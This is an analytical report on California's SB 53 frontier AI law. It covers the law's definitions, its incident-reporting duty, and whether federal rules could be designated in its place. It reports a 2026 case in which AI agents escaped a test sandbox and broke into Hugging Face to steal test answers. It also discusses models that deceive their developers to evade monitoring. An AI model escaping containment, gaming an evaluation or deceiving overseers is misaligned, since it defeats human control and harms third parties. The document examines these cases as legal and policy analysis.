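# Federal Deference and Definition Updates in California's SB 53

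## What SB 53 requires and which agencies administer it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the AI models trained with the most computation. It requires their developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) attribute SB 53's lighter requirements to a year of rethinking after that veto. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. As of September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

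Under the act, large developers write and publish their own safety rules and must then follow them. The act itself prescribes no safety standard. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

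SB 53 could become outdated if federal rules duplicate it or if the technology outgrows its definitions. To address the first problem, one clause lets a state agency accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's own. To address the second, another clause requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. How far each clause reaches depends on how the act divides duties between its sections and on who can amend its text.

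### The models and developers that the act covers

A series of definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code determines what SB 53 covers, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The language models behind today's chatbots are examples. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). This total, called training compute, measures how much computation was used to train the model, not what the model can do.

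The count of training operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company takes a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computation. Coverage thus starts during training, possibly months before release. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are businesses under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group's combined revenue exceeds that amount. Because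 the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

Most of those duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The act excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model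 made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### Section 22757.12: assessing risk and publishing the results

SB 53's central document is the *frontier AI framework*, which each large frontier developer must write, post on its website and comply with. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using its own models in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

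The state does not choose the thresholds or the mitigations, so the legal force of this duty comes from the words "comply with". In a February 2026 dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a high level of cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI had released it without the special safeguards its framework required at that level (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised in its framework, since California has no standard of its own for such safeguards.

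SB 53 also requires a frontier developer of any size to publish a *transparency report* when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a model.

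"Deploy" here means making a model available to third parties, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. A model used only in-house therefore requires no transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Section 22757.12 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

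### Section 22757.13: reporting incidents

Incident reporting falls on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The act lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
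4. A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

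These definitions are hard to meet. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against the four categories. Three require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause. Each element of the fourth was in doubt. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but public accounts did not settle whether they had deceived OpenAI. The evaluation was meant to draw out hacking skill, but not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was limited.

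Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, was more definite. He told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. On the agency's reading, the reporting duty that a federal rule could one day replace does not cover this real break-in by autonomous agents.

Section 22757.12 requires developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments, but the requirement to create a confidential channel for receiving them is in section 22757.13. A developer that satisfies section 22757.13 in another way must still send the summaries under section 22757.12.

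### Who administers the act

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects the information. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also report incidents. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. It may also share individual reports with other state agencies or the federal government. The act expressly gives the power to make regulations only to Cal OES, and only for designating federal rules.

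Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only large frontier developers face this penalty, which applies if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a forbidden statement, fail to report an incident, or violate their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The Attorney General's office also receives reports from whistleblowers, and a separate part of the act protects them from retaliation.

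The state can still investigate an event that falls outside the reporting duty. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was uncertain whether any developer was complying with SB 53 itself.

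SB 53 gives the Department of Technology an advisory role. The Department ordinarily approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes its role under the act as offering guidance to the Legislature on which developers the act should cover. The Department cannot fine a company, demand a document or change a definition under the act. The definitions are part of the statute, so the Legislature must pass a bill to change them.

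### The two updating clauses

The federal designation clause occupies the last three subdivisions of section 22757.13. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, provided that the document is also intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares its intent to follow the designated document and then does so, the state treats it as having met "this section" (*deemed compliance*), which means only section 22757.13. The developer must still produce the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) also described the clause as a pathway for incident-reporting requirements. He encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards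 and align the state's rules with them, which would have been largely unnecessary if the clause already covered the whole act.

Under section 22757.14, the definition review clause, the Department of Technology must assess recent developments and advise the Legislature on whether three definitions need changing, and in what way: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The section does not direct the Department to review the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of critical safety incident or the contents of the framework. The California Governor's Office press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the task more loosely, as recommending updates "to the law".

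### Deference and preemption

The designation clause is a form of deference that California chose. The Office of Emergency Services decides whether to designate a federal rule and must revoke the designation if the rule no longer meets the act's conditions. Under preemption, by contrast, federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into express and implied forms. The implied forms are conflict and field preemption, which a one-page guide from Duke University (2022) helps define.

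- *Express preemption* occurs when a federal statute or regulation states in its own words that it displaces state law.
- *Conflict preemption* occurs when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when obeying the state law would undermine the federal law's purpose.
- *Field preemption* occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states have no room to add rules.

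Congress can also include a savings clause in a federal statute to keep the statute from preempting certain kinds of state law.

Under its closing provisions, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Those provisions also override any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

A hypothetical federal rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days illustrates the practical difference. If the Office of Emergency Services designated that rule, a developer could choose to follow it instead of section 22757.13, but breaking it would still violate SB 53. If Congress instead barred states from requiring incident reports, section 22757.13 would no longer bind anyone, and California could not restore it by withdrawing a designation.

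## How a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty through a federal rule

A developer can follow a federal rule in place of section 22757.13 only after Cal OES designates the rule and the developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow it. Subdivisions (h) to (j) of the section, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), set out these steps, their legal effect and how the arrangement ends.

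Cal OES does not appear to have proposed or adopted any designation so far. In May 2026 its web page on the act, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed no designated federal rule and no draft regulation. The clause had not changed since enactment as of that month, according to the codified text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Any account of how the clause would work therefore rests on its wording, what state officials wrote about it, and some old California cases.

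### Designating a federal rule

Cal OES "may adopt regulations" that designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents, but the act does not require it to. The act sets no deadline for Cal OES to consider a new federal rule and gives developers no procedure for requesting a designation. In its floor analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated a fiscal estimate that assumed Cal OES would adopt regulations only "if warranted". Even if a federal rule matched California's word for word, developers would have to report the same incident under both rules until Cal OES designated the federal one.

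Only federal documents qualify. Cal OES could not designate the similar laws of New York and Illinois, nor a foreign law.

The federal document must pass two tests. Under the *equivalence test*, its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to those in section 22757.13, or stricter. Under the *purpose test*, the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The statute requires both, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) joined them with "or" in its summary of the act. If the purpose test alone were enough, Cal OES could designate a federal guide to testing models for dangerous capabilities even if it contained no reporting rules.

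The act does not define "substantially equivalent". Cal OES would presumably compare who must report, which events they must report, how quickly, and with what information. A federal document could be stricter on one point and laxer on another. For example, a rule that required reports within three days but covered only fatal incidents would have a shorter deadline than California's 15 days, but it would not cover a model that deceives its developer without injuring anyone. The shorter deadline seems unlikely to make up for that gap, but the act leaves the judgment to Cal OES.

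California also requires a 24-hour alert for imminent danger, which complicates the comparison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated the alert as an addition to the ordinary report, so a developer that alerts the police still has to report to Cal OES within 15 days. Both duties are in section 22757.13, and SB 53 frees a developer from both if it follows a designated federal rule. If the federal rule had only a ten-day deadline, Cal OES would have good reason not to designate it, because doing so would remove the state's emergency alert without replacing it.

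The purpose test relies on SB 53's own definition of catastrophic risk. A general data-breach rule might require faster reports than California does and still fail the test, because its purpose is to protect personal data. It is less clear how closely the harm a federal document addresses must match California's definition. If Cal OES insisted on the same casualty and damage figures, few federal documents would qualify unless their drafters had copied SB 53. Under a more workable reading, a document would qualify if it was meant to address harm of the same kind and on a similar scale.

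### Declaring, complying and leaving

After a designation, any frontier developer, large or small, can opt in by declaring to Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal rule. The act does not specify a form for the declaration or require Cal OES to approve it. But a developer that reports to a federal agency without first making the declaration must still report to California.

From then on, the state treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards. If the developer has two incidents in a year and reports one on time but misses the other, this protection covers only the one it reported.

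The case is harder if the federal rule has a gap. Suppose the rule covers three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, Cal OES has accepted it as substantially equivalent, and a developer following it discovers an incident of the fourth kind. If "extent" refers only to how well the developer follows the federal rule, the developer has complied fully and does not have to report the incident to Cal OES. If "extent" also refers to how much of section 22757.13 the federal rule covers, the developer must report it.

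The wording favors the developer because it ties the extent of compliance to the developer's conduct and does not refer to overlap between the state and federal rules. The Attorney General could answer that the act's closing provisions call for it to be liberally construed to serve its purposes. Cal OES could prevent the dispute by designating only federal rules that cover all four kinds of incident.

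Deemed compliance lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. A developer can withdraw at any time, without giving notice or reasons. The act has no transitional rule for an incident still unreported when deemed compliance ends. A developer that withdraws eight days after discovering an incident presumably has seven days left to report it to Cal OES, since California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery.

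Although Cal OES can choose whether to designate a rule, it must revoke the designation if the rule no longer passes both tests. That could happen if a federal agency weakened the rule, or if California changed section 22757.13, the state law the rule is compared with. For example, if the Legislature cut the state deadline to five days, a ten-day federal rule might no longer be equivalent. But the act does not require Cal OES to monitor designated documents, and it sets no deadline for revoking a designation.

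### The duties that remain

A developer that follows the federal rule is deemed to comply only with "this section" (22757.13). Under the same subdivision, failing to follow the rule violates "this chapter", which covers all the duties SB 53 places on frontier developers. Because the Legislature used both terms so close together, it probably did not write "section" by mistake for "chapter". The duties to assess catastrophic risk and publish the results still apply because they are in section 22757.12.

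Descriptions of the clause have often been less precise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection referred to federal rules that comply with "this bill". On the day of the signing, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly. The clause offers that harmonization only for incident reports. Morrison Foerster described this limit correctly, despite the mistake over the two tests.

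A large developer's own framework could also limit its use of a federal rule. Section 22757.12 requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must comply with its framework. If the framework promises a report to Cal OES within 15 days, the developer must still send that report after opting for a federal rule. To drop that commitment, it would need to amend the framework and, if the change is material, publish and justify the change.

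### What the federal route changes

Federal guidance is ordinarily voluntary. But a developer that declares under SB 53 that it will follow a designated guidance document violates California law if it then fails to meet the document's standards. This applies for as long as the declaration stands, even if no federal agency could enforce the document.

This effect may reach beyond incident reporting. The violation provision refers to the designated document's standards and does not limit them to those on reporting. If a guidance document also recommended certain safety tests, a developer that followed its reporting rules but skipped a test might be in violation. The act's penalty provision is narrower. For incidents, it applies to a developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13", which would not cover a skipped test. Cal OES could remove the problem by designating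 only the reporting part of a document, if a court agreed that it has the power to designate part of one.

California may receive fewer reports. The act expressly allows Cal OES to designate a federal rule that does not require developers to report to the state. Cal OES would then have no report to review or to pass on to the Governor and the Legislature. Its annual summary would also shrink, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

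Critical safety incidents are likely to be rare, so if a few large developers chose to follow a federal rule, the summary could be nearly empty. Readers could not tell whether few incidents had occurred or whether developers had reported them to the federal government instead.

One argument for accepting this loss is that a federal agency could see incidents from the whole country. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also thought the clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. But Newsom also wrote in his signing message that SB 53 would strengthen California's own ability to monitor and respond to these incidents, which is difficult if the state does not hear of them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise lists getting enough information on serious incidents to government among California's remaining tasks.

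Cal OES could ask the federal agency for copies, and members of the public could still report incidents to the state. Cal OES probably could not make developers send copies, since a developer that meets the federal standards has complied with section 22757.13.

### What a missed federal deadline would cost

The earlier example of a ten-day federal reporting rule shows how these provisions work together. Suppose the rule covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, includes a 24-hour emergency alert, and requires developers to report to a federal agency.

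| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Cal OES's regulation designating the federal rule takes effect. |
| 15 September | A large frontier developer declares that it will follow the rule. |
| 1 November | The developer discovers that a model used in-house deceived it to get round its monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. |
| 11 November | The federal deadline passes. |
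| 14 November | The developer reports to the federal agency. |
| 16 November | California's ordinary 15-day deadline would have passed. |

The developer has violated SB 53, although it reported within the 15 days that California normally allows. Sending Cal OES a copy on 14 November would not undo the violation, because failing to meet the federal standard is itself a violation. Withdrawing the declaration on 12 November would also have been too late. If the developer had withdrawn it on 10 November, it could have met its state duty by reporting to Cal OES within the next six days, though it would still have had to answer to the federal agency.

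The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The penalty seems to cover a report filed three days late, because it applies to failing to report "as required" and missing the deadline would otherwise carry no penalty. The developer might argue that it did report, but this seems to be the weaker argument. The short delay would be a reason for a smaller penalty. A federal agency might also impose its own penalty, since SB 53 does not displace duties under other laws. Whether a state may punish the breach of a federal duty is a question of preemption.

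The act gives the developer no grace period to correct its mistake. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had asked for at least 60 days to fix violations in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed. The groups also objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. California's own reporting rule partly meets that objection by allowing developers to amend a report later. A developer following a federal rule could amend its report only if that rule allowed it.

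A developer might reasonably decide not to use the federal route. If the federal rule already binds it, opting in saves only the California report, which needs little more than a date and a short explanation, but the developer then risks a state penalty for missing a federal deadline. If it had never opted in, it could have reported to Cal OES on 14 November and complied with SB 53. Opting in looks more attractive if Cal OES and the federal agency would otherwise disagree about which incidents count, or if the developer wants to share sensitive details with only one government.

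California might not learn of the missed deadline anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It depends on them even more when a developer has reported an incident only to a federal agency.

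If the same developer had revenue of $400 million, missing the deadline would still violate SB 53, but the Attorney General could not seek the penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. The smaller developer would face less direct pressure:

- The federal agency could still act against it if the federal rule is binding and carries a penalty. If the designated document is voluntary guidance, this pressure disappears.
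- An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents could report the violation to the Attorney General, and the developer could not lawfully retaliate. This protection covers violations by frontier developers of any size, and a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who sues successfully over retaliation.
- General state law might apply if the developer had publicly claimed to follow the federal standard. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation*, note that California's False Advertising Law may still apply to a developer's compliance with the duty to publish a framework. The same reasoning could extend to a false claim about incident reporting.

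For a small developer following voluntary guidance, then, the guidance is binding but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring it.

### Whether a designation can follow later federal changes

If Cal OES designates a federal rule with a ten-day reporting deadline and the federal agency later extends the deadline to 30 days, it matters whether the designation covers the original rule or the amended one. California's constitution limits the Legislature's ability to delegate its lawmaking power, and a state rule that automatically adopted future federal changes could violate that limit.

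The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937). It concerned a state law that coordinated limits on orange and grapefruit shipments within California with federal limits on shipments between states. The court wrote that a state may adopt existing federal rules by reference, but that courts generally treat an attempt to adopt future ones as an unconstitutional delegation. One section of the law applied federal orders "heretofore or hereafter made", but the court avoided ruling on it. It upheld a different section, which required the state's Director of Agriculture to hold a hearing and find that the federal rules served the purposes of the California law before issuing a similar state licence.

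A designation under SB 53 resembles the scheme the court upheld. Cal OES would examine an existing federal document and apply the tests the Legislature wrote. The legal doubt is about later amendments to that document, which Cal OES would not have examined.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres, Inc.* (1948) shows how courts deal with that doubt. California's Alien Land Act allowed Japanese nationals to lease property to the extent permitted by "any treaty now existing" with Japan. The treaty ended in January 1940. That September, a company owned mainly by Japanese nationals signed a new lease on a theater in Stockton, and the landlord later argued that the lease was void.

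The court said that a statute referring to a *specific* law adopts that law as it stood at the time, regardless of later amendment or repeal, while a statute referring to a *general* body of law also adopts later changes. The wording of the Alien Land Act could have supported either reading. The court had "grave doubt" that the Legislature could let the federal government's future acts control state law, so it treated the reference as specific. The treaty's terms therefore remained part of California law after the treaty ended, and the lease was valid.

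If Cal OES named a particular federal rule, a court following *Palermo* would probably read the designation as covering only the version Cal OES had examined. This would matter most if the federal agency later relaxed its rule.

| Change to a designated ten-day rule | If the designation is frozen | If the designation follows changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agency shortens the deadline to five days. | SB 53 still allows ten days, though federal law allows five. | A developer that reports on day seven violates both laws. |
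| The agency extends the deadline to 30 days. | The developer must still report within ten days or withdraw its declaration. | A report on day 25 is enough until Cal OES revokes the designation. |
| The agency repeals the rule. | The old text remains the standard until Cal OES revokes the designation. | The developer has no federal standard left to meet and must return to California's own rule. |

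Two arguments support reading a designation to cover later amendments to the federal document. First, Cal OES must revoke a designation when the document no longer passes the tests. If the designation covered only the original text, the document could fail them only if California changed its own law or the federal government dropped it, so the Legislature seems to have expected designated rules to change. Second, developers choose whether to opt in and can withdraw if they dislike an amendment, so Congress would not be imposing future rules on unwilling Californians through state law.

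These arguments have some force but may not be enough. The duty to revoke also makes sense if designations are frozen and Cal OES is meant to update or withdraw them once they are out of date. A developer's freedom to leave does little for the public, which would lose the state's standard whenever a federal agency relaxed its own.

Lawyers still worry about the old rule. *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (California Corporate & Securities Law, 2013) applied *Brock* to a section of the state's securities law that purports to incorporate future changes to federal statutes, and found a constitutional problem. Cal OES could avoid this problem by designating a dated version of a federal rule and adopting a new regulation after each amendment. This would be slower, and developers might have to work with two versions in the meantime.

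### A broader model in California's climate law

California had already used a much broader equivalence clause in SB 261, a 2023 law. The California Legislature's *AB-154 Greenhouse gases* (2025) amended the law and contains its current text. SB 261 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. Insurance companies are exempt.

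A company can meet this duty with a report prepared under the rules of any national government, other governmental entity or regulated stock exchange, if those rules require disclosures consistent with the framework named in SB 261. It can also use a suitable framework voluntarily. No state agency has to designate the alternative first, and the company does not have to declare that it is using one.

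SB 261's clause is also broader than SB 53's in a more important way, because it accepts a substitute for the risk report, the law's central duty. SB 53 accepts a substitute only for incident reporting, not for its central risk document, the frontier AI framework. However, SB 261 still requires the company to post the report on its own website, so California can read it whichever rules the company followed. Under SB 53, the substitute report may never reach the state.

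SB 261 has provided little practical experience so far. A federal appeals court has barred the state from enforcing it while a legal challenge continues, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) is accepting voluntary reports, according to its *Climate-Related Financial Risk*. SB 261's text does show that the Legislature knew how to accept equivalent risk reports when it wrote SB 53. If a federal law requires AI developers to publish a risk framework, a large developer could try to write one document that satisfies both governments. That document would still have to cover all ten matters on California's list.

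## Which existing federal instruments could qualify

As of December 2026, no federal instrument appears to pass both of SB 53's tests. The federal documents on frontier AI contain no known rules for reporting incidents, and the main federal reporting scheme covers cyberattacks on infrastructure, not the behavior of AI models. Bills pending in Congress do not count until they become law.

The table below applies the tests to five federal candidates and one European one:

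- The *pre-release access framework* comes from a June 2026 executive order and lets developers show new models to the government before release.
- The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* is a set of safety commitments that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
- *CIRCIA*, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents.
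- The *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The EU's *Code of Practice* sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Instrument | Federal law, regulation or guidance? | Covers the four kinds of incident? | Deadlines as strict? | Aimed at catastrophic risk? | Would it pass? |
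|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access framework | Possibly guidance, but unpublished | No known reporting rule | None known | Probably | No |
| White House Accord | Doubtful, as a signed commitment | No known reporting rule | None known | Probably | No |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Probably guidance, if a federal agency issues them | Unlikely | Not yet known | Probably | Unlikely |
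| CIRCIA | Yes, a law, but its final rule is pending | Parts of the first three at most | Yes for ordinary reports, no for emergency alerts | No | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, guidance | No | It has none | Only in part | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Most, with doubt about deception | Yes for ordinary reports, no for emergency alerts | Yes, among other risks | No |

### The pre-release access framework

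Under the June order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the framework as voluntary.

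The federal framework would probably pass the purpose test, since examining a model before release is a way to assess its dangers. But such an examination doesn't replace incident reporting. A developer might use a model in-house for six months before release and discover in the second month that the model had deceived the company to evade monitoring. If the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, California would require a report within 15 days. Under the federal framework, the government might first see the model months later and never learn of the incident.

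The framework could include an undisclosed reporting duty. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details. SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES from designating an unpublished document, and Cal OES could perhaps read the terms in confidence and find them equivalent.

Designating a secret text would still be very difficult, because designation requires a regulation and California's rulemaking procedure generally requires an agency to make available any document that a regulation incorporates. The public could not comment usefully on a comparison with a text it could not read. A developer outside the federal program would not know what it was agreeing to follow, and the Attorney General would have to prove in court that a developer had broken a standard nobody else could read.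 In practice, the federal government would have to publish at least the reporting terms.

A binding federal order would not necessarily qualify. CSIS notes that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive blocking non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That directive was compulsory, but it restricted access to models rather than setting a standard for reporting incidents.

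### The White House Accord

The Accord commits its signatories to four layers of oversight, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board supervision, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling the companies to police themselves.

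The Accord fails the equivalence test because it does not require internal teams or outside auditors to report their findings to the government within a fixed time. Its arrangements could still help a company notice a critical safety incident. An internal team might find that a model had evaded its controls, and an outside auditor might find that managers had ignored the team's warning.

The standards due in January seem unlikely to change this. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls would ordinarily cover how those teams work rather than what a company reports to the government. If the drafters added reporting rules, Cal OES would have to compare them with California's, as it would any others.

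It is also unclear whether the Accord is a "guidance document", a term SB 53 does not define. Federal agencies ordinarily use the term for a general statement of policy or interpretation that they issue to everyone concerned, but the Accord is a set of promises by six named companies.

The best argument for including the Accord is that SB 53 lets developers follow a document by "meeting the standards stated by" it, so the document need not be binding. If the President signs a text that states safety standards, a developer can meet them even if it was not one of the original six.

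The act's wording, however, suggests that agreements with the federal government do not qualify. A closing provision in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts developers where the act strictly conflicts with "a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". The Legislature thus had such agreements in mind but left them out of the designation clause. By contrast, SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have let a developer satisfy some of the bill's requirements through an agreement with a federal agency.

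A signed commitment therefore probably does not qualify, although a federal agency could fix this by issuing the same terms as guidance for all developers. The White House is considering making the Accord a binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A regulation would have the right form, but it would still need reporting rules.

### Cyber-incident reporting under CIRCIA

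CIRCIA is the only federal candidate in the table with definite reporting deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

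These duties will not take effect until CISA issues a final rule, and it has missed Congress's deadline for doing so. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and that the deadlines are set but the rule's scope is still open. On 10 November, Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review.

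The delay alone might not rule out designation, because SB 53 accepts a law that "imposes or states" reporting requirements, and the 2022 statute already states the two deadlines. The larger problems are who must report and what they must report.

If hackers stole a frontier model's weights from an AI company covered by CISA's final rule, the company would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. CIRCIA would be stricter than SB 53 in this case, because SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

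CIRCIA would be a much weaker fit if the danger came from the model itself, because it places the duty to report on the organization that suffers a cyber incident. When agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a rule of this kind would have required a report from Hugging Face, if it counted as critical infrastructure, and not from OpenAI as the agents' developer. CIRCIA probably wouldn't cover a model that deceived its own developer without compromising any computer system, or one that helped someone make a biological weapon, even if the weapon killed hundreds of people.

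CIRCIA's deadlines also match California's only in part. Its 72-hour limit is stricter than California's 15 days, but its 24-hour limit applies to ransom payments and does not replace California's alert for imminent danger to life.

CIRCIA also probably fails the purpose test. Congress wanted the government to have more information about cyberattacks on essential services, whatever tools the attackers used. A frontier model could carry out such an attack and cause harm that meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but if that overlap were enough, almost any cybersecurity rule would pass the test.

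The final rule could still differ from what companies expect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that four years after CIRCIA passed, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). That effort may reduce duplicate cyber reports, but it would not extend the rule to deception by AI models.

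### Guidance from NIST and its AI center

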